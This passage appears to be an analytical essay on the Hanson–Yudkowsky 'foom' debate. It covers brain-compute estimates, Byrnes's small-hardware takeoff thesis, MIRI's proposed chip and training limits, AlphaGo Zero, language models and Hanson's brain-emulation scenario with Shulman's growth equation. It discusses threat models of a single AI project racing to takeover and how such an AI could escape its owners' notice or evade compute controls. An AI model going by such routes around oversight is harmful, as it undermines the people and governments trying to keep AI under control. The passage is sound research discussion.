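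Others doubt that there is much waste to remove. Jacob Cannell argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* that brains are already "reasonably pareto-efficient", so a designer could not improve them much in one respect without making them worse in another. He also thinks intelligence requires a predictable amount of compute. One reader objected that the same reasoning would seem to rule out the leap from chimpanzees to humans. Another expected software alone to bring a 10-fold to 1,000-fold improvement before progress had to wait for new hardware, which would be a huge gain but well short of what Yudkowsky's 1996 desktop would need.

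### Training a mind and finding the algorithm

All these figures are for running a mind. Researchers must first discover how to train one, and then train it. A mind that runs on one chip could still take a warehouse full of chips to train, and researchers might need many such warehouses for the experiments that lead to the right design.

*Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Each of its "anchors" is a biological quantity that might indicate this amount. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP per second, that is 10^24 FLOP over a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The evolution anchor is the computation that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history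 performed, about 10^41 FLOP. Cotra gave most weight to anchors in between, which start from a neural network about as powerful as the brain and extrapolate how much training it would need. She combined the anchors with forecasts of cheaper hardware, larger budgets and better algorithms, and arrived at a median date of around 2050.

Yudkowsky replied in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), treating Moravec's forecast as an early example of the same mistake. He argued that brains and AI programs use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that general AI must arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought the amount of compute needed would depend on methods nobody had yet discovered.

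Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, answered that he valued Cotra's framework more as a loose upper limit than for its exact date. If scaling up known methods would be enough by some date, a better method could only bring that date forward. It seems to me that this limit holds only if known methods would be enough when scaled up.

Yudkowsky did not accept that they would be. His objection also counts against his own guess about desktops, which he reached by starting from the brain and adjusting for its defects.

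Training runs have since passed the lifetime anchor. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, several times Cotra's figure for a lifetime, but it could not do everything an educated adult can. If the brain estimates are roughly right, people already had enough hardware to train a human-level mind, but their algorithms used computation less efficiently than a child's brain does. In 2025 a commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* estimated that a human lifetime's computation was roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP and would cost about $200,000 to buy, and expected the price to fall to around $30,000 within five years.

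Byrnes noticed a related puzzle about the ratio of training compute to running compute. A brain learns and acts at the same speed, so training it takes about as much compute as running it for a billion seconds. When he extrapolated from language models instead, the ratio came out about ten million times higher, and he had no good explanation for the difference. Who could train future AI depends heavily on which ratio applies.

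### Byrnes's "brain in a box"

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes uses these estimates to defend a version of the old idea that a sudden takeoff could start from a small machine. He argues that large language models will never reach superintelligence, and that another kind of AI will get there with very little compute. He expects it to work like the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times. The design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet it allowed people to invent farming, science and rockets. He concludes that a much better learning algorithm exists and that nobody has found it yet.

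He guesses that one consumer gaming GPU would be enough to train such an AI from scratch and to run it. He also thinks that once it does anything impressive that language models cannot, another 0 to 30 person-years of research would make it superintelligent. The change might take two years at most, or happen within a single training run. Unlike Yudkowsky, he doesn't think this requires recursive self-improvement, because an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already be past the critical point. He guesses that this is probably 5 to 25 years away.

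An obvious objection is that if such a powerful algorithm existed, somebody would have found it. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he lists a few ideas that did come late, such as wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was unproved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize, and suggests that its proof might still turn out to be simple. These examples show that a valuable idea can stay hidden for a long time, but not that AI research is missing one. His evidence for that is the cortex. He doesn't expect language models to find the new algorithm on their own, only to serve as ordinary research tools.

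Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to *Foom and Doom 1* that he expects weaker versions of any new method to come first, perhaps combined with language models. An early version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, so people would first use it on huge clusters. He expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He also argues that a method with a simple core can still be slow to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but getting them this far took many years.

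Another commenter added that evolution works by small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. Byrnes replied that his claim concerns only the period between the first impressive results and superintelligence, and that a brain-like AI might do nothing impressive until it was almost complete. A third commenter supported him with the example of a steam engine. Engineers developed the modern steam engine through a series of cruder ones, but if you copy it piece by piece, it may not run until you add the last piece.

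Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about what would slow the process down. Byrnes can't think of an obstacle that would let the new AI do impressive things but keep it from superintelligence for long. Greenblatt thinks developers would have to make the algorithm efficient gradually, and that in the meantime they would depend on how fast they could get more chips. He accepts that people might find a new kind of AI and that it might improve quickly, but he thinks hardware would matter because the first version will probably be inefficient. The history of AI supports him on this point. The brain proves, as Byrnes argues, that an efficient design is possible, but it doesn't show how efficient the first human attempt will be.

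### What one gaming computer can do

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has some direct evidence on how quickly AI abilities move from data centres to single machines. It compared the best language models with those that fit on one gaming GPU costing less than $2,500. In data up to August 2025, the small models matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on a test of graduate-level science questions in December 2024. In July 2025, EXAONE 4.0 32B, a model from the South Korean company LG that fits on a single GPU, scored 74%.

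The change over a longer period is larger. GPT-4 scored 31% on the same test in June 2023, and by an unofficial estimate it had 1.8 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In March 2025 an LG model with 7.8 billion parameters scored 63%. So gaming computers that people already owned in 2023 could have done much better on this test than the best AI of the time, if anyone had known how to build the small model.

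This supports a limited version of the claim that existing machines suffice, but it doesn't show that a small team with a small machine can be the first to reach a given capability. Developers train these models on large clusters, and some of the models learn from the outputs of a larger model that must be built first. The newer ones also write long chains of reasoning, so they use more computation per answer than their size suggests. Epoch AI adds that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

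### Limits on chips

Governments can limit AI by limiting chips only if dangerous AI needs a lot of them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a plan for MIRI to limit both chips and training. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

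For present methods, the limits are fairly consistent with one another. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a hidden cluster of the permitted size could not quickly train a model that exceeds the ban's threshold. The limits would restrict much less if the claims about the brain are right. On Carlsmith's estimate, the same 16 chips could run 16 human-level minds, and on Byrnes's 10^14 they could run 160. Byrnes expects training to take perhaps a couple of weeks, whereas a single RTX 4090 would take almost four years to reach even the monitoring threshold.

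Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because their plan depends on AI continuing to need large amounts of compute. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a result that now needs 10^24 FLOP would need only 10^22 in a little over four years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests that the fall is 16-fold to 60-fold each year, which would cut the time to between 13 and 20 months. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

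They worry more about sudden advances, because a steady decline would at least give warning. A new kind of AI that used far less compute could defeat the chip limits altogether. They hope to control the research itself, partly because they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it. Inspectors could interview these people, protect whistleblowers, and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods.

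Byrnes thinks that governments are very unlikely to stop researchers from experimenting with small models and publishing the results. He expects that once the new method is known, tens of thousands of groups and individuals around the world will be able to train a superintelligence. He also fears that campaigns against large language models will help the people he considers most dangerous, the researchers looking for a replacement, because they can present their work as the safer alternative.

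Even if training still requires large clusters, a hardware overhang complicates any pause. If chip factories keep running while training stops, more hardware will be available when somebody breaks the agreement or finds a better algorithm. Scher and colleagues would let existing chips keep running current AI under inspection, but they acknowledge that a country that abandoned the agreement might then be able to move quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. That delay would protect people against projects that need a data centre, but a project that needs only a gaming PC could still go ahead.

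## The case that progress comes from many small improvements

Hanson doubted that a small project could get far ahead of everyone else on any computer, however good its idea was. He opened the main exchange in November 2008 by imagining UberTool, a company that makes tools for improving tools. Such tools can improve each other in a loop, as when better software helps engineers design better chips, which then run better software. Hanson thought that this sometimes makes a set of tools improve very quickly, but that the burst usually runs out. He counted at most three bursts in human history that had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

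UberTool believes it has found the next one. It plans to sell very little, keep its main improvements to itself, and use each round of tools to build the next. It expects its costs to eventually fall so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. He also asked why anyone who would turn UberTool down should expect a small AI project to take over the world by improving itself.

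### Engelbart's team

Hanson thought Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1968, six years after publishing his plan, Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. His team had many of the key ideas of modern computing and spent years using its own tools to build better tools.

Engelbart's team never got far ahead of the rest of the world. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Its tools don't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that traveling to the future to see modern software would have helped the team much. He thought most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

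Another possible explanation is that computers were too expensive. Few people could afford a machine with a mouse and a graphical display before the 1980s, so a large community of users could hardly have formed earlier. We can't tell from Engelbart's story whether he lacked small insights or cheap hardware.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have pulled ahead, but he attributed this to the kind of tool Engelbart was building. Suppose Engelbart expected easier editing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into dealing with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2%, because the software doesn't help with the hidden mental work of finding good sentences and arguments. The team was also tiny. If a team creates only 1% of the technical progress it uses and gets the rest from outside, becoming 50% more productive speeds up its progress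 by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky thought the outcome would be different if UberTool were itself a mind and could take over more and more of the intellectual work that the outside world had been doing.

Hanson and Yudkowsky gave similar forecasts for a company that makes tools for people, but disagreed about AI. Yet by Yudkowsky's own arithmetic, an AI project can't pull far ahead until its AI does a large share of the research the project depends on. Until then, the project is in much the same position as Engelbart, who built tools for people to use.

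### How innovations spread

Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be small when competitors need parts from one another, when information leaks, and when shared standards make leaked information easy to use. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added that competitors vary more if they have very different designs, or if their output quickly makes them better at producing more.

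To judge which factors would matter most for AI, Hanson looked at what he called growth modes, long periods of fairly steady growth that each ended when a much faster one began. He counted four: animal brains (about 600 million years ago), humans (2 million years ago), farming (10,000 years ago) and industry (200 years ago). Extrapolating from these, he estimated that the next change would take a few years at most and that the economy would then double every week to every month. Although this would be a fast takeoff, the way gains were shared after earlier changes made him doubt that one project would win. Early humans displaced their rivals, who could not copy them. Farming spread about half through farmers taking over land and half through their neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. Northern Europe gained a lot from industrialising first, but it needed trading partners, and other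 regions could copy it.

He attributed the trend mainly to information leaking more easily. He also thought that farming and industry had themselves depended on accumulation. People could settle down once they knew enough about local plants and animals. Industry had to wait until the economy was big and dense enough to support networks of specialists. This view of growth led him in 2008 to put the odds of a sudden leap by one hand-coded AI at under 1%, compared with the 10% or more that he attributed to Yudkowsky.

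Four events are a small sample. Yudkowsky complained that people in these debates play "reference class tennis", with each side choosing the past events that suit it. Hanson replied in a 2013 post, *Foom Debate, Again*, that the history was a useful but weak guide. He argued that dozens of new factors had affected growth over the past few million years, but growth had suddenly sped up and stayed faster only three times. He therefore thought that one more factor, such as AIs being able to redesign themselves, would probably not be enough to cause another such change. He wanted people to rely on concepts that a research community had already tested, mostly those from the economics of growth.

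In 2008, Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only ideas that people could have tested beforehand. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. This concession is important because Yudkowsky thought people trying to predict AI would be in the same position.

Even if AI projects share everything with one another, people might not benefit. Nobody can install an AI's improvements in a human brain, and Yudkowsky compared humans in such an economy to "a country that no one can invest in". If Hanson is right, a single AI is less likely to win, but people could still fall behind.

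### Cities, Cyc and shared standards

Hanson expected most of the small improvements in AI to be content, which for him included habits and strategies as well as facts. He compared minds to cities. By one estimate, the land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because people wanted to be near the others there. Nobody understands in any depth why New York works so well. Hanson predicted that few people would move to a better-planned city built in the desert, because a city works by getting a lot of details right.

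The analogy has a weakness, because a new city has to attract people away from the old ones, while a new AI can read everything people have written without taking it away from anyone.

In 2008 the obvious source of content was Cyc, for which Lenat's team wrote common-sense facts by hand. They hoped it would eventually know enough to learn by reading and asking questions. Hanson was impressed by its size and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge if knowing a lot mattered as much as Lenat thought. He also admitted that it held only a small fraction of common sense and that it gave little hope of human-level AI soon.

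Yudkowsky thought nearly all of this knowledge was fake. He suggested replacing every English name in a program with a random string of letters and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, but Cyc would have almost nothing left, because its symbols for "Paris" and "France" meant something only to the people reading them. Hanson replied that people couldn't hold a conversation either if you replaced every word they spoke or heard with a random string.

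Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores both men's forecasts after the release of GPT-4, notes that the best AI systems don't need Cyc's knowledge. By 2011 Hanson had acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind. But Cyc was only one way of getting content into a machine, so its failure doesn't show that content is unimportant.

The two men also disagreed about whether AI systems could share what they learned. Yudkowsky observed that every project had its own design and that nobody sold ready-made knowledge to plug into a new AI. He thought even two copies of the same program would have trouble exchanging the ideas each had built after first seeing an apple, because each would have developed its own internal language. He expected improvements to an AI's code to be just as hard to pass on, so the gains would stay inside one project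 and compound there.

Hanson replied in his post *Shared AI Wins* that new technologies usually begin with many incompatible designs and then settle on a few. Some early cars ran on steam, for example. Once a standard takes hold, most competitors work on small variations of it, and people who start from scratch rarely beat groups that can build on one another's work. He thought AI would develop the same way. He also called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence just by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture.

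### The Jane Street debate

At Jane Street in 2011, Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights the size of Judea Pearl's work on causality were still missing. He was sure the number was more than one and fewer than a thousand, but he said this was more an intuition than something he could easily quantify.

He also stressed how fast computers are. A mind running a million times faster than a human brain would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Hanson pointed out that everybody else has fast computers too. Speed could make the whole economy grow faster without helping one project beat the rest. To win alone, a project would need a design advantage large enough to outweigh everything the rest of the world was learning and sharing.

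Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed most sharply about chimpanzees. Yudkowsky argued that the roughly five million years since our common ancestor were too few for evolution to add much new machinery to the human brain. Since humans do science and chimpanzees don't, he concluded that a small change in architecture must have made an enormous difference. Hanson thought the important change was that humans became able to pass on culture through language. Culture brings little benefit until a species can accumulate enough of it, so the effect could be large even if the change in the brain was small. He also thought chimpanzees could do many human jobs if they were willing to take orders.

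When Yudkowsky asked whether a domesticated chimpanzee would make a good scientist, Hanson avoided the question by answering that many laboratory jobs don't need much intelligence. His better reply was to ask how many changes as large as the one from chimpanzees to humans remain. If humans got ahead mainly because they became able to accumulate culture, they could make that gain only once, and AIs will have human culture from the start. Yudkowsky thought one or two more such changes might be enough.

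In his summary after the debate, Hanson relied mainly on research about innovation. He took it to show that most of the value comes from many small advances, and that even big ideas usually need small ones to support them. Christiano later defended a related view. Hanson made an exception for brain emulation, because a nearly correct copy of a brain is useless, so the first team to get it right could suddenly jump ahead.

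### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself and became superhuman within three days. The original AlphaGo had learned partly from expert games and used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both tasks and was stronger.

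Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. People had accumulated knowledge of Go for centuries, and the program did better without it. DeepMind also had not needed components from a whole economy of AI companies. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to far better than any human, without redesigning themselves. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

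Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists, and that he had never claimed all of them had been found. He argued that most real problems require complicated combinations of such tools, and that the hard part is usually managing the complexity. He considered one more tool for a narrow task weak evidence about whether a few simple tools could ever do most of the work in an economy. He agreed that neither view was easy to prove wrong.

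Go is also unusually well suited to machine learning, because a program can play millions of games against itself and the rules always determine who won. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and answered that people had still taken centuries to learn the game. His comparison is good evidence that machines can learn quickly, but only where they can practice easily and the results are clear. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II, where players can't see everything their opponent does, began by imitating human games. OpenAI's program for Dota 2, another complicated video game, did learn by playing itself, though people designed detailed rewards to guide it.

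DeepMind's lead in Go didn't last. Yudkowsky had suggested that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason was Google's special chips or DeepMind's special expertise. In May 2018, about seven months after the announcement, researchers at Facebook released a free program that used the published method and beat top professionals, which is the kind of leak Hanson had described.

In March 2018 Hanson proposed a test of whether progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy, meaning that a few big advances account for more of it than usual. If it is, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of the field's citations. In most fields, the distribution of citations has nearly the same shape once you divide each paper's count by the average for its field and year. Hanson expected recent machine learning to look much the same.

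However, citations measure attention. If researchers mostly cite whichever papers rank highest in their field, the spread of citations will have the same shape whether the best paper is slightly better than the next or a hundred times better. Hanson acknowledged this possibility but thought it unlikely.

### What language models changed

Large language models gave both Hanson and Yudkowsky some evidence for their views. Developers train them on a large part of everything people have written and work hard on choosing the text. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that Google's paper on PaLM 2 credits 18 people for work on the data, more than for the architecture. Hanson had said in 2008 that an AI would have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and language models did. But a general learning program picked up that knowledge from ordinary text, without anyone typing it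 in as facts, as Lenat's team had done. This is quite close to what Hanson had called a fantasy. Yudkowsky had described an AI that would absorb human knowledge from the internet, although he expected it to need several deep insights before it could start. Newer models also learn by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check, so human writing is no longer their only source of skill.

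Hanson did better on standards. Nearly all language models use the transformer, and many improvements to it also help with speech and images. Whether AIs can share knowledge directly is less clear. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* sides with Hanson here too, partly because people can combine two image generators by averaging their internal numbers. Several readers objected that two language models can't trade knowledge like this and that developers mostly train new ones from scratch. Averaging can work for language models too, if both started as copies of the same trained network. Models trained separately have different internal languages, as Yudkowsky expected, but they can all write English, so one model can learn from another's answers. Some of the small models that run on gaming PCs got part of their ability this way, so the barrier matters much less than he thought.

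Companies have also become more secretive. OpenAI never published GPT-4's size or design, for example. Rivals still matched its performance within about a year, so either the important ideas leaked or others could find them independently.

Yudkowsky has since said that Hanson didn't think something like GPT-3 should exist, and that he himself had argued in 2008 for architectures that work across many subjects. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that a search of the book did not find this argument. Yudkowsky did make a similar one, that an AI couldn't match people at a job like biology research without being able to learn many other jobs too. He compared the alternative to an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. Language models have turned out to be broad in this way, which counts against the future he took Hanson to expect, where it would take many specialised AIs together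 to match a person.

A simple design can still take many steps to get right. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, attributed GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 to many small improvements. The leading companies also sell access to their models, whereas UberTool would have kept its best tools to itself. One reader of the assessment thought Yudkowsky was more accurate about general architectures and how soon AI would arrive, and Hanson about large, expensive projects that sell their output to the world. That seems about right to me for the years up to GPT-4.

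Hanson still thinks a sudden AI takeover is unlikely. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%, though he and Yudkowsky define catastrophe somewhat differently. In 2023 he argued again that such a takeover would require many unlikely things. An AI would have to find a far better way of improving itself than anyone else had found. The method would have to work across a very wide range of tasks and keep working for a long time, and the AI's owners would have to fail to notice or stop it.

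Human researchers did most of the work behind the models in this comparison, and they publish papers, change jobs and talk to one another. An AI that does research inside one company doesn't have to do any of these things. If AIs eventually make most of the improvements, Hanson's forecast will depend on whether their discoveries still spread to other companies.

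## Brain emulation as a hardware-paced takeoff

Hanson had thought most about one kind of machine researcher, the brain emulation, which he later called an em. To make one, people would preserve a human brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each one through a powerful microscope. Software would trace the neurons and their connections from slice to slice. A computer would then run a model of the whole network, connected to a robot or a simulated body.

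Emulating a brain does not require a theory of intelligence. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for the technology, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) argue that it is enough to have a database of the brain's low-level details and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Similarly, a programmer can write software that imitates an old games console and runs its games without ever studying how those games work.

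Brain emulation is the clearest case of a takeoff whose pace would depend on hardware. It requires good scans, good models of cells and enough computing power. The cell models depend on new knowledge of how neurons respond to signals and how learning changes them. But many laboratories can collect that knowledge piece by piece, without having to explain why the brain is intelligent.

### Hanson's scenario

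In *Emulations Go Foom*, posted on 22 November 2008, Hanson described how brain emulations, or ems, might arrive. He argued that an em that costs more to run than a human worker earns is of little direct use, but exclusive rights to one that costs less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. A project with a 1% chance of success might therefore be worth a trillion dollars to society. Hanson doubted that anyone could raise that much, because too many smart-looking people make crazy claims. He expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade and show the others what to avoid.

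Eventually one project would produce an em that was clearly sane and cooperative. Hanson thought its lead over rival projects would be about a year at most, because news of the success would attract enormous investment and he couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain.

The first em might be very expensive. Its makers would try many shortcuts, checking each time that the em stayed sane. Hanson expected them to cut the cost by several factors of ten fairly easily, after which further savings would be much harder. A few key insights would help a lot, but "most gains would come from many small improvements".

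A project would start selling ems once they were much cheaper than human workers in at least one profession. Selling them might leak secrets, but the revenue would be hard to resist. Regulators and employers might need months or years to adjust. The first team to make an em might not be the first to sell one, and the first seller might not be the first to reach very low costs. Getting costs that low would also depend on suppliers, marketing and thousands of production details. Hanson thought the leading country might come to dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but he couldn't see how anyone would take over the world.

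The economist James Miller added in a guest post that people would see ems coming. A group with $300 million could rent about $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand hours, and might use them to run a single em at a tenth of human speed. Everyone could then expect falling hardware prices to make ems cheap within their lifetimes. Miller thought this warning would lead governments to spend trillions on a race and neglect safety to win it.

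### An economy that manufactures its workers

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes the economy that might follow. Hanson assumes that ems arrive within about a century, when other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability. In his scenario, the economy then doubles every few weeks.

Hanson does not think that ems' ability to think quickly would make such an economy grow quickly. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so one em at a thousand times human speed costs about as much as a thousand ems at human speed.

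Hanson puts more weight on the idea that factories could make workers as fast as they make machines. A company today can buy more machines, but it can't manufacture people to operate them, so each extra machine adds less. In a common textbook formula, output is *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3), where *K* is machinery and buildings and *L* is labour. Doubling only *K* raises output by 26%. Doubling *L* as well doubles output, and the larger economy can then double both again in the same time. This growth comes mainly from making more computers and machines. Hanson thinks innovation would still matter greatly, though less than it does now.

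Hanson bases his estimate that the economy would double every few weeks on the time today's factories would take to duplicate their own mass and on the trend in past growth modes. If the economy doubles every three weeks, it grows about 170,000-fold in a year. But a typical em in the book runs at about a thousand times human speed, so it would experience each doubling as taking almost 58 years, which is slower growth than people are used to now. Hanson expects the whole era to last only a year or two of ordinary time.

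Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason, objected on Econlib (2016) that the world economy will never double in a year, let alone a month, because there are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. Yudkowsky asked in the comments which piece of infrastructure couldn't be doubled in a year with any amount of technology, and pointed to molecular nanotechnology. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that such growth will never happen, but a weaker one for the first years after ems arrive, when people would still have to use existing factories.

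Hanson's estimate from factories has a similar weakness. A factory can make its own weight in goods every month without making another factory. More ems would require more chips, and a new chip factory takes years to build and depends on machines from a long chain of suppliers. The economy might double every few weeks once ems had redesigned that whole chain, but probably not before.

### Shulman's equation

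Shulman replied to Hanson the same day in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, pointing out that a project with profitable ems can put them to work on improving ems. An emulated engineer costs less than a human one and can study an unfamiliar subject at high speed, then be copied many times. The project would then have enough experts and be limited only by the computers available to run them.

He defined three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years that people and ems have spent on improving the design. The hardware base, *h*, is the amount of computing hardware the project has. The efficiency, *e*, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on *s*. The project therefore has *h* × *e* researchers at work, and

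d*s*/d*t* = *h* · *e*(*s*).

Shulman held hardware, *h*, fixed in the short run and argued that steady doubling would require *e* to be a very specific function of *s*, different for each value of *h*. Improvement would become extremely slow with much less hardware, while ten times more would cause an immediate explosion.

He didn't say what function *e* might be, but a simple choice is *e* = *c* · *s*^*a*, where *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how well research pays: adding 1% to the stock of research raises efficiency by about *a*%. When *a* is 1, the solution is *s* = *s*₀ · exp(*hct*), where *s*₀ is the starting stock. For any other value,

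*s* = [*s*₀^(1−*a*) + (1 − *a*)*hct*]^(1/(1−*a*)).

Suppose the project's first ems would double the research stock in one year if their efficiency never improved. The table shows how long the first three doublings take when their efficiency does improve.

| *a* | First three doublings | With ten times the hardware | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.9, 14.1 and 19.9 months | 1.0, 1.4 and 2.0 months | Each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last |
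| 1 | 8.3 months each | 0.83 months each | Steady doubling |
| 1.5 | 7.0, 5.0 and 3.5 months | 0.70, 0.50 and 0.35 months | Infinite after 24 months, or 2.4 with more hardware |

Ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times faster and changes nothing else. If each doubling takes longer than the last on a small computer, the same is true on a large one. This holds for any function *e*, because *h* only multiplies the speed. If you measure time as τ = *ht*, the equation becomes d*s*/dτ = *e*(*s*), which doesn't contain *h*.

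When *a* is 1, the stock doubles at a steady rate whatever *h* is, so Shulman was wrong if he meant that steady doubling needs a different kind of function for each amount of hardware. He was right in the narrower sense that a given doubling time requires a different *c* for each amount of hardware. For the stock to double once a year, for example, *c* times *h* has to equal about 0.69, so ten times the hardware would require a *c* a tenth as large.

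Shulman also wrote that when the hardware base is small, diminishing returns may cancel out the gains from each improvement. But in his equation, returns diminish with the amount of research done, regardless of how long it takes. A project with few computers progresses more slowly, so it also uses up the easy improvements proportionally more slowly.

For more hardware to turn slow progress into an explosion, Shulman needs to assume that some other process runs at a rate the project's computers don't speed up. For example, knowledge might go out of date. Suppose the project loses a fraction δ of its useful knowledge each year, so that d*s*/d*t* = *hcs*^*a* − δ*s*. If *a* is 1.5, growth explodes when *s* is above a threshold of (δ/*hc*)², but below it the project loses knowledge faster than it gains it. Ten times the hardware lowers the threshold by a factor of 100, which could move a project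 from below it to above it. Shulman's post contains nothing like this, though, and his *s* can't fall, because it counts all the research ever done.

He probably assumed that the rest of the world keeps moving at human speed. If the project in the table with *a* at 0.5 has a one-year lead, then in that year, on its original hardware, its research stock grows 2.25-fold and its ems become 1.5 times as efficient. With ten times the hardware, the stock grows 36-fold and the ems become six times as efficient. With a hundred times the hardware, they become 51 times as efficient. Each doubling still takes longer than the one before, but the growth would look like an explosion to rivals.

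Shulman had some reason to expect large gains. A few thousand humans would still have been making good progress when ems first became cheaper than human engineers, so he thought millions of excellent researchers should achieve much more, even with diminishing returns. But he assumed in his equation that a thousand researchers get as much done in a year as one does in a thousand years. Sandberg's worry about discoveries that must be made in sequence applies here too. If progress rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, ten times the hardware speeds it up only about threefold. Running ems faster instead of making more of them would avoid some of this loss, but not where they have to wait for an experiment.

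### Whether cheap researchers widen the lead

Hanson first responded that Shulman had made a basic economic mistake. He argued that a company that profits from a product becomes richer, but other rich companies can also pay for research. Yudkowsky answered that this project's product is researchers, so whoever has the cheapest ems gets the cheapest research. Hanson told him to review opportunity cost, which is what you give up by using something yourself.

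Suppose an em costs $20,000 a year to run and customers will pay $150,000 a year to rent one. If the project keeps an em for its own laboratory, it gives up $150,000 a year in rent, the same amount a rival would pay. On this reasoning, the project earns large profits, but its research is no cheaper than anyone else's. Hanson added that if buying wholesale from yourself were a big advantage, companies would form large cooperatives to do so. In practice, conglomerates are usually less efficient than separate firms.

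His argument works if the project has a fixed number of computers, because every em it uses for research is then one it can't rent out. But if the project can get more computers at the ordinary price, it can run another em for $20,000 without losing a customer. Its research is then cheaper until several companies can make ems at that cost and competition pushes the rent down towards $20,000. Hanson and Shulman therefore disagreed mainly about how long one project would be the only one able to make ems at that cost.

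Shulman thought the leading developer had good reasons to keep its technology to itself. Selling it would risk losing control of it, and improving it privately for a time would make it far more valuable. Yudkowsky noted that many software companies keep their source code private and sell only services. Miller objected that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow whatever it needed to catch up. Shulman agreed only if lenders could count on being repaid, and he doubted that courts could enforce a debt against a company that had gone through an intelligence explosion.

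Emulated workers might help a project keep its secrets. Shulman imagined a project that scans a few experts who share its aims and runs millions of copies of them. Hanson doubted that the copies would stay united, since twins fight and ideological movements split. He also expected companies to scan people chosen for their sanity and earning power, who he thought were unlikely to be fanatically loyal. Neither had evidence about how a million copies of one person would behave.

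### Savings with and without understanding

Yudkowsky objected to an earlier step in Hanson's scenario, the efficiency gains of several factors of ten. He wrote that claiming people could emulate a whole bird is much weaker than claiming they could make the emulation vastly more efficient without knowing how birds work. He also thought that anyone who could make ems a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane could make them smarter too, so the economy would not remain one of ordinary human minds.

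Hanson replied that the first em would probably include far more detail than it needed, and that the roadmap said the same. The roadmap's estimates for a human brain show how much the level of detail affects the date. Each row gives two estimates of the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough processing power. The first assumes that the fast growth of supercomputers continues, and the second that prices follow the slower trend for ordinary computers.

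| What the model includes | FLOP per second | Memory | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire, and their connections | 10^18 | 8,000 terabytes | 2019 or 2042 |
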